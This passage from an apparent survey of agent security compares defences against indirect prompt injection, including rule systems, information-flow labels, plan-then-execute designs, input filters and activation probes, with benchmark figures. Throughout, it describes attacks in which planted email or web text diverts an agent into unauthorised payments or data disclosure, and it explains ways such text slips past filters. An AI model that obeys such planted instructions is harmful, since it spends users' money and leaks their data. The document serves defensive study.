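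A second method is to describe the rule in plain language and have a model turn it into code. Six of the 21 systems in Michael and Roesner's survey let users write permissions this way. Wang and colleagues tried it with OpenAI's o1 model, and the resulting rules stopped 87.26% of the risky code. For the household robot, they report that 95.56% of the actions the rules flagged were hazardous (precision) and that the rules caught 70.96% of all hazardous actions (recall). For the car, the rules prevented violations in five of eight situations.

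The errors made some rules too narrow and others too broad. A rule to protect important configuration files covered only the files named in the examples. Another was supposed to prevent damage from spilled liquids but banned pouring altogether, so the robot could not water a plant. Staff can find such errors by reading and testing the code before anyone uses it.

When a model writes new rules for each task, they can be much narrower, such as allowing only one payment to Acme and one email to the accounts mailbox, but usually nobody reviews them. Progent uses a model to write its initial rules for each task. Shivakumar and colleagues describe two related systems. Conseca, by Tsai and Bagdasarian, derives a policy from the purpose of the task. DRIFT, by Li and colleagues, plans the expected course of the task and validates the agent's actions as it proceeds. Shi and colleagues object that both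 rely on a model to generate the policy and lack a deterministic check like Progent's. Without such a check, ordinary code would not detect that planted text had loosened a later version of the rules.

Michael and Roesner examined whether 21 systems demand little work from users, define their rules formally and enforce them deterministically. None fully achieved all three.

### ActGov: refining rules with counterexamples

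Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, have a model write reusable rules before deployment and use a solver to look for gaps. The rules do not refer to particular emails or accounts. They refer to short records with a fixed set of possible values, grouped into seven semantic scopes:

| Scope | What it describes | Example for a payment |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The proposed call | It sends money |
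| Permission | What the task allows | The task includes a payment |
| Parameter | Where an argument came from and its role | The account number came from an email |
| History | Relevant earlier steps | The user has not yet given a required approval |
| Binding | Whether the intended and actual targets agree | The account belongs to the named supplier |
| External | Security of the destination | The account is on the trusted list |
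| Domain | The current stage of the task | The agent has already checked the balance |

Code fills in some records directly. A language model fills in others by choosing from a list of permitted values, and simple logic combines the results. The policy has three layers: the permissions for the task, prohibitions that always apply, and conditions that the agent must meet before certain actions.

The model drafts rules from the tools' specifications, examples of harmless tasks, and attacks that earlier rules failed to stop. The solver then searches for a record *r* and a decision *v* that fit the rules *P* but break a stated safety requirement *S*:

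∃ *r*, *v* : *P*(*r*, *v*) ∧ ¬*S*(*r*, *v*)

For example, the firm might require that the agent never pay an account whose number came from an email. If a draft rule checks only the supplier's name and the amount, the solver can return a counterexample in which the name is "Acme", the amount is €300, and the account number came from an email. The model revises the rule, and the process repeats until the solver finds no counterexample. An administrator then reviews the rules.

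The solver checks only the records, not the emails they are based on. If the model wrongly records that the account number came from the user, even a correct rule will allow the wrong payment.

Zhang and colleagues compared ActGov with other defences on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks often require the agent to follow legitimate instructions from third parties. The table gives their results with DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent's model. The utility figures are for runs without an attack.

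| Defence | AgentDojo: utility | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDyn: utility | AgentDyn: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | 6.1% | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| ActGov | 75.5% | 0.0% | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| Progent | 81.6% | 0.8% | 21.7% | 1.4% |
| DRIFT | 79.6% | 6.3% | 30.0% | 3.9% |

The figures for Progent and DRIFT come from a competitor's tests. ActGov also benefited from ten rounds of refinement on part of each benchmark, in which GPT-5.5 wrote the rules and people reviewed them. With five automatic rounds and DeepSeek-v4-pro writing the rules, ActGov's utility on AgentDyn was 53.3%. Two other models wrote stricter rules, which lowered it to about 30%.

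### Predictable rules and unforeseen situations

A reviewer can read a deterministic rule and work out in advance whether it will allow a given call. After an incident, the log can show which rule allowed the action. Text planted by an attacker cannot create an exception to such a rule, although it may distort facts that a model supplies to the rule.

But nobody can foresee every situation, even in a small application. Shivakumar and colleagues' first policy for the report required the message to be public and the recipient to be Alice. In their trials, models proposed five messages that met both conditions but did not contain the report. The researchers then required the text to come from the tool that removes private fields. They later found that an attacker's text could also pass through that tool, and preventing this took another rule.

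ActGov's results show more directly how much utility falls on unfamiliar tasks. When Zhang and colleagues used rules developed on AgentDojo to protect an agent on AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, but utility was 10%, compared with 60% for rules developed on AgentDyn itself. When they used AgentDyn rules on AgentDojo, utility fell from 75.5% to 22.4%.

Defenders of rules can cite Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for fail-safe defaults, that a system should err towards refusing. This is reasonable for a payment or a deletion, but less convincing for an agent that fails nine tasks in ten, since its users will probably switch the rules off. Progent's tests on AgentDojo suggest that updating the rules during a task helps, but someone who understands each expansion of the agent's permissions needs to approve it.

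The firm can avoid much of this difficulty by writing strict rules only for actions with clear limits and serious consequences. Payments qualify because approved payees and maximum amounts seldom change between tasks. Reading and summarising Acme's emails needs few rules of its own, as long as the agent cannot send an unauthorised payment or message because of what it reads.

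## Tracking where data came from

Most of the rules in the previous section test the values in a tool call. They can confirm that a payment is below the limit, but not whether the amount came from Acme's invoice or from a stranger's email. With *information-flow control*, the runtime labels each piece of data by source and secrecy, carries the labels over to the result when the agent combines data, and checks them before each action. Dorothy Denning published the mathematical model behind this method in 1976.

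### Labels and how they combine

An *integrity* label records whether someone untrusted could have influenced the data. A *confidentiality* label records who may read it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use two integrity levels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U), and express confidentiality as a set of permitted readers. In the invoice task, the labels might be:

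| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| The bookkeeper's request | T | Anyone |
| The approved payee list | T | The firm |
| The latest bank statement | T | The firm |
| Acme's invoice | U | The firm and Acme |
| The planted email | U | The firm and the outsider |

When the agent combines two pieces of data, *x* and *y*, the result is trusted only if both are trusted, and only people who may read both may read the result. If *i* is the integrity label and *R* is the set of readers:

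*i*(*x*, *y*) = T if *i*(*x*) = *i*(*y*) = T, and U otherwise

*R*(*x*, *y*) = *R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*)

This combination is called the *join*, written ⊔. Once the model has read the request and both emails, the integrity of its context is T ⊔ U ⊔ U = U, and only the firm may read the result. Everything the model writes from then on gets the same label, because the runtime cannot determine which parts of the context influenced the output.

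### Two checks before an action

The first check asks whether untrusted data influenced the action. It applies to *consequential* calls, such as payments and deletions. The runtime allows a call to tool *f* with arguments *a*₁ to *a*ₙ only if

*i*(*f*) ⊔ *i*(*a*₁) ⊔ … ⊔ *i*(*a*ₙ) = T

where *i*(*f*) is the label of the context in which the model chose the tool.

The second check asks whether the recipients may see the data. The runtime allows a call that sends data *d* to a set of recipients *Q* only if

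*Q* ⊆ *R*(*d*)

Suppose the planted email makes the model try to send the bank statement to the outsider. The call fails the first check because the context is untrusted, and it fails the second because only the firm may read the statement. With the second check alone, the injection could still trigger a message, but the message would reveal nothing new to its recipient. The receipt for the accounts mailbox passes the second check because that mailbox belongs to the firm.

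In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) let a message through if the recipient is on the data's list of permitted readers or if the decision to send it came from a trusted request. For example, a bookkeeper can ask the agent to send a statement to an outside accountant who is not on the list. An attacker's email cannot trigger the same disclosure because it is not a trusted request.

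The payment fails the first check because the context is untrusted and the amount comes from an email. The strict rule therefore blocks both the $1,240 that the bookkeeper wants to pay Acme and the outsider's $1,900.

### Ways to let the right payment through

The firm could relax the rule in three ways:

- *A fixed output format.* A second model with no tools reads the invoice and may return only a number. A number cannot contain an instruction to forward the bank statement, so the firm might accept untrusted numbers as payment amounts. As with the bank token, an altered invoice could still raise the payment to $2,000.
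- *An endorsed source.* The bookkeeper confirms that Acme's invoice is genuine, and the runtime changes its label to T. The payment then passes if the planted email has stayed out of the context. If the invoice contains a hidden instruction that the bookkeeper missed, the agent will treat that as trusted too.
- *A question to the user.* The runtime holds the payment and shows the bookkeeper the payee and amount. This costs the bookkeeper a decision for every payment.

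A fourth approach makes the labels more precise. RTBAS, a system by Zhong and colleagues, tracks labels through the agent but tries to identify which inputs mattered to each output. It examines the model's attention, the internal weights that link its output to parts of its input, or asks a language model to judge. If the planted email had no influence on the payment, its label need not spread to the payment. Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) object in *ROPE* that such model-based judgements expose the agent to injected content again. An attacker who can influence the judgement can obtain a trusted label, so RTBAS gives up some certainty to block fewer legitimate actions.

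### FIDES: keeping untrusted text from the planner

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, which keeps most untrusted text out of the context of the main model, called the *planner*. When a tool returns a field whose label is more restrictive than the planner's context, FIDES stores the field in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. A *quarantined* model with no tools can read the contents. Simon Willison proposed this division between two models in 2023.

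For the invoice, it would work as follows:

1. The mail tool returns two messages. The planner sees the sender addresses, which the mail server has authenticated, but only variable names in place of the text.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model to extract the total from Acme's message. FIDES stores the answer in another variable.
3. The planner calls send_payment with Acme's account number from the approved list and the name of the variable that holds the total.
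4. The runtime inserts the actual amount, works out the labels and applies the policy.

The decision to pay and the account number are now trusted, and only the amount is not. The strict rule would still block the payment, but a rule that requires only the decision and the account number to be trusted would allow it.

FIDES can also record the type of an answer in its label. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, a choice from a short list carries slightly more, and free text has no fixed limit. A policy can therefore accept an untrusted "yes" in a consequential action and reject an untrusted paragraph. If the planner needs the full text, it can open the variable, but the planner's context then becomes untrusted and later consequential calls fail the first check.

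Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o and an attack in which the planted text names the tools to call. After they corrected the benchmark's scoring by hand, 152 attacks succeeded against an undefended agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none with the checks on. Hiding text in variables prevented most of the attacks, but the checks were needed to stop the rest because the planner sometimes opened a variable and followed the instructions inside.

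The figure of zero successful attacks depends partly on what counts as an attack. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successes against FIDES with the checks on. The manual review excluded attempts the policy blocked, actions it permitted, and attacks that only altered text.

The protection cost a good deal of utility. The table gives the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| AgentDojo application | No defence | Labels and checks, without hidden variables | FIDES with checks |
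|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Travel was the exception for two reasons. Many of its tools are allowed to run in an untrusted context, so hiding text brought no benefit, and GPT-4o handled the variables poorly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

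Many of the banking tasks failed because the policy worked as intended. In these tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as scheduling a payment. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so the policy blocks the payment. Fixed output types might help with some of these tasks, but Costa and colleagues did not test them because most AgentDojo tasks did not need them.

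### PRUDENTIA: asking about the source

When the runtime blocks an action, it can ask the user for approval instead of ending the task. Kolluri and colleagues therefore argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to information-flow control, because they counted every blocked action as a failure while letting undefended agents act without any approval. In practice, many agents ask before each consequential action, so Kolluri and colleagues think it is better to measure how many of those approvals the labels make unnecessary.

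They propose two measures. One is the total number of approvals the user gives on tasks that the agent completes. The other is the completion rate with at most *k* approvals per task:

TCR@*k* = (tasks completed with *k* or fewer approvals) / (all tasks)

TCR@0 is the share of tasks that the agent finishes alone.

PRUDENTIA, the successor to FIDES, gives the planner information that FIDES withholds. Tool descriptions state which policy applies to each tool, and the planner tracks the label of its own context. Before the planner opens a variable, it is supposed to explain why it needs to and list the calls it expects to make afterwards. It can then ask the user to endorse the contents, or open them without endorsement and accept an untrusted context.

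Endorsement saves the most effort when one source leads to many actions. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email that lists ten things to do. If the user endorses the email, the agent can do all ten without asking again; otherwise the user has to approve ten separate calls. PRUDENTIA does not let users give blanket approval for releasing confidential data, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the particular message.

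These are the results on AgentDojo with GPT-5 as the model:

| Agent | Completed with no approvals | Completed with unlimited approvals | Total approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential call | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Labels and checks, without hidden variables | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| PRUDENTIA | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

PRUDENTIA's advantage depends on the model. With GPT-4o, it needed more approvals than FIDES (23.8 against 7.8), completed fewer tasks alone (42.5% against 50.3%), and cost more per task (about 4–6 US cents against 1.5–3.3 cents).

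The AgentDojo runs measured the number of approvals, not how well users decide what to approve. The runs included no attacks, and Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a user would approve every legitimate call and stop every malicious one. This assumption matters more for endorsement than for single approvals. A user who approves a bad payment loses that payment, but endorsing a malicious email removes the integrity check from everything the agent does because of it.

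Kolluri and colleagues also ran PRUDENTIA on WASP, a benchmark that plants instructions in simulated GitLab and Reddit pages. Attackers diverted an undefended agent in 14.6–61.1% of cases, depending on the model and site. No attack succeeded against PRUDENTIA, which needed no approvals. But the users' tasks were to post a comment or vote for a post, and neither task requires the agent to read what strangers have written.

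### Plans made before reading

*Plan-then-execute* designs take the same idea further. The model writes the whole plan from the user's request before the agent reads anything untrusted, and the software then carries it out. For the invoice, the plan might be:

```
invoice = latest attachment from Acme, past 7 days
total   = number extracted from invoice
send_payment(Acme, total)
send_mail(accounts mailbox, receipt)
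```

The planted email cannot add a fifth line to the plan or change the order of the lines, because the model that wrote the plan never reads the email. Untrusted data can only fill in values, such as the total.

CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues, is the best-known example. According to Ma and colleagues, it turns the request into a program and records the source of each value. In *AGENTSYS*, Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini. No attack succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29.97% of tasks, compared with 63.54% for an undefended agent.

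ACE also plans its steps from trusted inputs. It makes an abstract plan, turns it into a concrete one, and then executes it. Wen and colleagues argue that such systems gain security by fixing the sequence of tool calls, and so cannot adapt when a tool returns something unexpected.

### AgentSys: discarding what the agent does not need

Wen and colleagues tried to keep that flexibility. In an ordinary agent, a planted instruction stays in the context, so the model processes it again at every later step. In four-step AgentDojo tasks, attacks succeeded 60.53% of the time when the agent encountered the planted text in the first round, 15.38% in the second, and 5.88% in the third.

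AgentSys creates a temporary *worker* for each tool call. Before the main agent receives any result, it declares the fields it needs, such as a supplier's name and a total. The worker reads the raw result without access to the user's request or the earlier conversation, and returns only a small structured record. The main agent keeps this record, and the system discards everything else the worker read.

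A worker can call further tools to complete its record. A separate model checks any such call that could change something. This model receives the user's request and a list of previous calls, but no raw tool results. If it rejects the call, another model removes text that looks like an instruction, and the worker retries a limited number of times.

| Version of AgentSys (AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini) | Utility without attack | Attack success rate |
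|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.54% | 30.66% |
| Full system | 64.36% | 0.78% |
| Separate workers only | 56.10% | 2.19% |
| Checks and text removal only | 62.49% | 8.62% |

The separate workers provide most of the security, and the added checks restore the lost utility. On Agent Security Bench, the attack success rate was 4.25%.

AgentSys does not offer the same kind of guarantee as FIDES. The main agent accepts any record in valid JSON, a standard format for structured data, and a text field in that record can still contain an attacker's words. The checking model also does not review the main agent's own calls. If the "supplier's name" in the record were a sentence asking for a second payment, only the main model's judgement could prevent that payment. The low attack success rate shows that such attacks seldom worked when they used AgentDojo's fixed texts.

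### ROPE: rules about accepted origins

Labels treat every email as equally untrusted, but the bookkeeper did ask for the invoice "Acme sent". ROPE, the system by Ma and colleagues, uses such wording to decide which sources to accept. It recognises three kinds of trusted origin:

- the user's request and verified identity
- content from a source that the user named and the platform can authenticate, such as an email with a verified sender
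- the user's own protected records, such as the log of completed orders.

Before the task starts, a language model reads the request and a reviewed list of sensitive parameters. It sets a rule for each parameter without seeing any tool results. For the invoice, it could require the account number to come from the firm's protected payee list and allow the amount to come from Acme's authenticated email.

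While the agent works, ordinary code compares each sensitive value with the texts that its rule accepts. If *x*ₚ is the value of parameter *p*, and *S*ₚ is the set of values that appear in those texts, the code allows the call only if

*x*ₚ ∈ *S*ₚ for every sensitive parameter *p*

The outsider's $1,900 appears only in the planted email, so ROPE blocks it. If the model misread Acme's $1,240 as $1,420, ROPE would block that too, unless $1,420 also appeared in the invoice.

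This check is looser than the first label check because the planted email can stay in the model's context and influence which tool the model chooses, as long as every sensitive value has an accepted origin. If the planted text persuaded the agent to pay Acme's invoice twice, both payments would pass because they contain only accepted values. A number from the wrong line of the invoice would also pass. ROPE also requires any value to come from the platform or pass an origin check before it is written to the protected records, so that the agent cannot turn a false account number into a trusted one.

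Ma and colleagues tested ROPE on AgentDyn, which includes legitimate third-party instructions. With GPT-4o-mini and no attack, ROPE completed 36.7% of tasks, compared with 18.3% for DRIFT, 6.7% for Progent and 46.7% for an agent with no defence. Attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time against ROPE and 49.6% of the time against the undefended agent. Across four models, ROPE's attack success rate stayed between 0.2% and 0.3%. The figures for the rival systems come from ROPE's developers, but the comparison supports their main point that a rule can let an agent use outside data without trusting all of it.

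### What the guarantees cover

Costa and colleagues prove that their method can enforce *explicit secrecy*, which means that secret data never flows directly into a place an attacker can observe. Secrets can still leak indirectly. For example, if the agent sends a public message only when the firm's bank balance is below zero, anyone who sees the message learns something about the firm's finances, even if the message doesn't contain the balance. Preventing such leaks would essentially mean forbidding every public action after the agent has read anything secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

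ROPE proves that a value that appears only in text an attacker can write never reaches a parameter that requires a trusted origin, however the attacker words the instruction.

Both proofs assume that the tools work correctly and that the user's request is genuine. Neither covers a malicious tool description or a model that misunderstands its task. The proofs also leave three larger gaps.

False data can still pass through a permitted plan. An email can contain an instruction to return an empty summary, and if the quarantined model follows it, FIDES will deliver the empty summary because the plan called for a summary. False data can also reach the user through the agent's reply. In one of Kolluri and colleagues' test runs, PRUDENTIA looked for a password reset link in the user's mailbox and opened an email without endorsement, because it predicted no consequential calls afterwards. No policy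 check applies to such a reply, so it could give the user a false link.

Wrong labels are hard to notice. FIDES infers an email's readers from its sender and recipients, although people may have shared it more widely. Costa and colleagues, who developed FIDES, suggest that a system might raise a document's label to trusted after a classifier finds no prompt injection, but they warn that this would weaken the guarantee. Their test doesn't measure the effect of wrong labels, because they marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, which ensured that the labels were correct for those attacks. A firm would have to label its data without knowing which fields attackers will use.

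The last gap concerns tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads. Costa and colleagues put 43.8% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 42.9% of its Slack tasks in this category, but only 5% of its office tasks. In their survey of prompt injection, Wang and colleagues argue that many defences look better than they are because the usual benchmarks contain too few such tasks. A defence that ignores outside text scores well if the user's request already contains everything the agent needs. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences on tasks that require the agent to act on what it reads, and none combined strong security, high utility and low delay.

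### Replanning and the role of judgement

Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, conclude that general-purpose agents must be able to change their plans and policies while they work. In one of their examples, a user asks for last week's sales figures, and the billing service replies that it has moved to a new address. An agent with a fixed plan can only repeat the failed call. A coding agent that runs tests and fixes the failures is even less able to plan ahead, because each fix changes what fails next.

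The plan could include branches for expected errors, but nobody can list every error in advance. Branches also give an attacker some control, since a false error message can send the agent down the branch the attacker wants.

Fixed policies have similar problems. Xiang and colleagues discuss a rule from CaMeL that allows a payment only if the recipient comes from the user. The rule blocks a user's request to pay the bill from a given address when the payment details are in the bill. Yet it allows a payment to a friend for flowers when the agent got the price from a web page altered by an attacker, because it does not restrict where the amount comes from.

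If outside data can change the plan, the system has to separate legitimate changes from malicious ones. Code cannot easily determine whether a new web address serves the user's purpose, so Xiang and colleagues accept that a language model, or another learned model, must make some of these decisions. They would limit the model's input to a structured description of the proposed change, such as "replace this address with that one", and leave out the web page that prompted it. The model would decide only whether the change fits the task.

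They suggest two ways to reduce the model's role further. In the first, the agent states which instructions it intends to follow, and ordinary code traces each one to its source and either rejects any from outside or refers it for review. In the second, a model writes a small program to check a tool's result before the agent uses it. To extract a company's fourth-quarter revenue, for example, the program would accept only a number from the right cell of the right table and ignore the surrounding prose.

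This approach gives up the complete formal guarantee that motivates much of the work on labels. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge this and compare the agent to a human assistant, who can be deceived but does not obey obviously malicious instructions from strangers. They aim to make simple attacks fail and sophisticated ones take a lot of effort. Supporters of strict labels could reply that an attacker who finds one successful method can reuse it against many agents.

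The paper offers examples but no experiments, so it does not establish how well a restricted judge would resist a determined attacker. Even a structured description can include text the attacker chose, such as the new web address. The paper's case against fixed plans is stronger, and ROPE's results on AgentDyn support part of it. ROPE fixes the rules for a task but not the sequence of calls, and it completed about twice as many AgentDyn tasks as DRIFT, which checks the agent's actions against an expected course.

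## Filtering what the agent reads

Labels record where a text came from, but not what it contains. An input filter checks or alters the text itself after a tool returns it and before the runtime adds it to the message list. In the invoice task, the filter would act on the two emails that the agent's first search returns.

| Kind of filter | What it takes in | What it outputs | What the system then does |
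|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Untrusted text | The same text, marked or encoded | Warns the model, through the system prompt |
| Injection classifier | A tool's result | A label or score | Usually blocks the whole result |
| PromptArmor | A tool's result | A yes or no, and the suspicious passage | Cleans the result by deleting the passage |
| Activation probe | Numbers inside the model as it processes the result | A score | Warns the model or blocks the next action |

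### Marking untrusted text

*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez et al., 2024) describes three ways to mark outside text. *Delimiting* puts a symbol before and after it. *Datamarking* puts a symbol between all the words, as in "Please^pay^this^invoice". *Encoding* rewrites the text in a form such as base64, a string of letters and digits that a capable model can decode. In each case, the system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text.

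Hines and colleagues tested the three methods on 1,000 synthetic documents, each with an instruction to drop the task and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents without a defence, the attack worked in 50–60% of cases. A warning in the system prompt barely helped. Delimiters cut the rate by about half, datamarking reduced it to 3.1%, and encoding to 0%. Encoding also made GPT-3.5 Turbo worse at ordinary language tasks, so they recommend it only for the most capable models.

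An attacker who learns the delimiters can write the closing symbol and put instructions after it, so Hines and colleagues advise against delimiting. Datamarking that only replaces spaces leaves an attack written without spaces unmarked. Hines and colleagues suggest choosing a new random marker for each request and inserting it at random positions. If the marker has *k* characters from a set of *N*, an attacker guesses it with probability 1/*N*ᵏ. For five characters from a set of 30, this is about one in 24 million.

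*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version of text marking that inserts a marker every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body. It worked mainly by breaking up the tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) in phrases that trigger an injection. The marking may therefore disrupt familiar attack phrases more than it teaches the model to recognise untrusted text. According to the paper, it is also likely to work poorly in some languages.

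Results with agents have been weaker than those with summaries. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that spotlighting lowered the attack success rate from 37.8% to 27.6% with GPT-4o and from 11.9% to 3.8% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but raised it from 11.9% to 14.9% with Llama 3.3 70B. The paper describes spotlighting as the use of special delimiters, the version that its inventors advise against, so datamarking or encoding may work better than these figures suggest.

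### Classifiers that flag injections

An injection classifier is a model, usually a small and fast one, that developers have trained on examples of harmless and malicious text. If it flags a tool's result, the runtime typically withholds that result from the agent. Li and colleagues tested three such classifiers on AgentDyn, where every task includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party. These are their results with GPT-4o:

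| Classifier | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| ProtectAI | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |

ProtectAI and PIGuard stopped nearly all the attacks but made the agent almost useless, because they could not tell helpful instructions, such as a checkout page asking the user to log in, from malicious ones. Some of the researchers who tested these filters had also developed PIGuard, so they had no obvious reason to understate its performance. PromptGuard 2 left harmless material alone but let many attacks through. When it did detect an injection, the runtime discarded the whole result, including information the agent needed.

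DataSentinel checks text with a model deliberately trained to be vulnerable to prompt injection. It asks the model to output a secret key while processing the text. If the key is missing, the model probably followed an instruction in the text instead.

### PromptArmor: removing the injected passage

Discarding an entire email because of one sentence wastes the rest of it. In their survey of prompt injection, Wang and colleagues found that only six of 41 defences could act on a single passage or anything smaller. One that can is the system that Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptArmor*, built from an ordinary language model without further training:

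1. The runtime sends the tool's result to a *guard* model before the agent reads it.
2. The guard answers whether the result contains an injected instruction and, if so, copies out the passage.
3. Ordinary code finds the passage in the original and deletes it. The guard's copy may differ in spacing or punctuation, so the code searches for the same words in the same order, with any characters between them.
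4. The agent receives what is left.

Shi and colleagues tested PromptArmor and other filters on AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as the agent's model. They counted an attack as successful if any of four wordings worked.

| Filter | False positives | False negatives | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 64.3% | 54.5% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-3.5 | 11.24% | 15.74% | 51.4% | 6.8% |
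| PromptArmor with GPT-4o | 0.07% | 0.23% | 68.7% | 0.5% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 | 0.56% | 0.13% | 72.0% | 0.0% |
| ProtectAI classifier | 28.41% | 22.03% | 29.7% | 18.9% |
| DataSentinel | 0.10% | 48.78% | 46.4% | 38.6% |

GPT-4.1 followed over half of the attacks when it was the agent, but missed almost none when it was a guard whose only job was to look for them. The wording of the guard's prompt can make a large difference. GPT-3.5 missed 60.2% of injections until the researchers added a definition of "prompt injection" to its prompt. Model size also matters. A Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters wrongly flagged 62.6% of clean results when it answered directly, and missed 75.7% of injections when it reasoned first. With 32 billion parameters, both error rates were close to zero.

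Shi and colleagues also tested PromptArmor with AgentVigil, a program that repeatedly rewrites attacks and keeps the ones that work. The attacks it developed against PromptArmor succeeded 0.3% of the time, and the same attacks succeeded 37.0% of the time without a defence. This is better evidence than a test with fixed wording, but it covers only one automated method of finding attacks.

Tool results in AgentDojo seldom contain harmless instructions, so the low false-positive rates are less certain elsewhere. Acme's invoice might end with "Please pay $1,240 within 14 days", and the guard must keep that sentence while deleting the outsider's request for $1,900. Li and colleagues did not test PromptArmor on AgentDyn.

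### When almost every document is harmless

A large share of the material in benchmarks is hostile, but very little of the material in an ordinary mailbox is. As a hypothetical example, an agent might read 100,000 documents, 10 of them hostile, using a filter with a false-positive rate of 1% and a false-negative rate of 10%.

| | Filter raises an alarm | Filter lets the document through |
|---|---|---|
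| 10 hostile documents | 9 | 1 |
| 99,990 harmless documents | About 1,000 | About 98,990 |

About 0.9% of the alarms are real: 9 / (9 + 1,000). For half of them to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one false alarm per 11,000 harmless documents. None of the filters in the AgentDojo test came close to that rate. At the rates measured there, PromptArmor with GPT-4o would raise about 70 false alarms in 100,000 documents, and the ProtectAI classifier about 28,400.

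If the system blocks every flagged document, the agent loses about 1,000 harmless ones to stop nine attacks. This may be acceptable for an agent that collects background reading from the web and can use another page instead. The invoice agent has no substitute for Acme's invoice, so a false alarm ends the task. Blocking also lets outsiders disrupt the agent, because anyone who can add a comment to a shared document can make the filter withhold the whole document.

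Cleaning a document does less harm when the filter raises a false alarm, because it removes only a passage, but that passage may contain information the agent needs, such as the amount due. Warning the model preserves the information, but the model may still follow the attacker's instructions. Warning the user about each document would produce more than 100 alarms for every real attack.

When the filter flags a document, a firm can also tighten other controls for the rest of the task. For example, the agent could still read a flagged invoice but would need the bookkeeper's confirmation before paying. A false alarm would then lead to one unnecessary question, and only if the agent tries to do something consequential. A hostile document that the filter misses would not trigger this check, so the ordinary limits on payments and recipients still have to apply.

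### Defences that made agents more susceptible

In April, Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026) reported in *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* that some simple defences made matters worse. They tested nine open models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on AgentDojo's banking tasks. They combined 16 user tasks, nine attacker goals and four attack styles to produce 576 cases. The *hijack rate* is the share of cases in which the agent called the tool the attacker wanted.

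The six defences were a warning in the prompt, spotlighting, keyword filtering, paraphrasing the outside text, a language model as judge, and the "sandwich" method, which repeats the user's request after the outside text. The table gives results for two of the models:

| Defence | Qwen-2.5-14B: hijack rate | Qwen-3-14B: hijack rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 81.9% |
| Sandwich | 99.3% | 83.0% |
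| Language model as judge | 100.0% | 83.9% |
| Prompt warning | 99.7% | 86.3% |
| Keyword filtering | 98.4% | 86.5% |
| Paraphrasing | 99.8% | 86.8% |
| Spotlighting | 98.8% | 88.7% |

With Qwen-3-14B, spotlighting led to 39 more hijacks than no defence. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the added material distracts the model. The sandwich method led to only six more, which could be chance. Qwen-2.5-14B had little room to get worse. With a third model, Mistral-7B, every result was between 99.1% and 99.8%, with or without a defence.

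These are fairly small models that follow almost any instruction, so the study does not show that spotlighting harms stronger ones. Still, its results and the Llama result on AgentDyn are a good reason to test a filter with the model it will protect. A defence that helps GPT-4o may do nothing for a cheaper replacement or even increase its risk.

### Probes on the model's activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, known as its activations or *hidden state*. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. The usual kind is linear. If **h** is the hidden state, the probe learns a list of weights **w** and a constant *b*, and calculates

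*z* = **w** · **h** + *b*

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ)

where *p* is the estimated probability of an injection. Because the model produces the hidden state anyway, the probe itself adds little work.

Zhu and colleagues trained probes to separate hijacked runs from normal ones. With the threshold set so that 5% of normal cases raised an alarm, the probes caught between 85.7% and 100% of hijacks, depending on the model. For Qwen-3-14B, a probe caught 97.1% of hijacks when applied as the tool's result arrived, but only 53.0% when applied as the model wrote its next tool call. The researchers trained the probes on 80% of the runs and tested them on the rest, so both sets contained the same kinds of attack.

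Dong, Liu and colleagues ran a more demanding test in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (August 2026). They used eight open models, from Qwen3.5-2B (2 billion parameters) to Kimi-K3 (2.8 trillion). Their probes estimated whether the latest tool result contained an injection, regardless of whether the model obeyed it. They combined four sets of applications, four system prompts and six attacks into 92 usable settings, and trained the probes on eight of them. The strictest test used 16 settings whose applications, system prompt and attack were all absent from the training settings.

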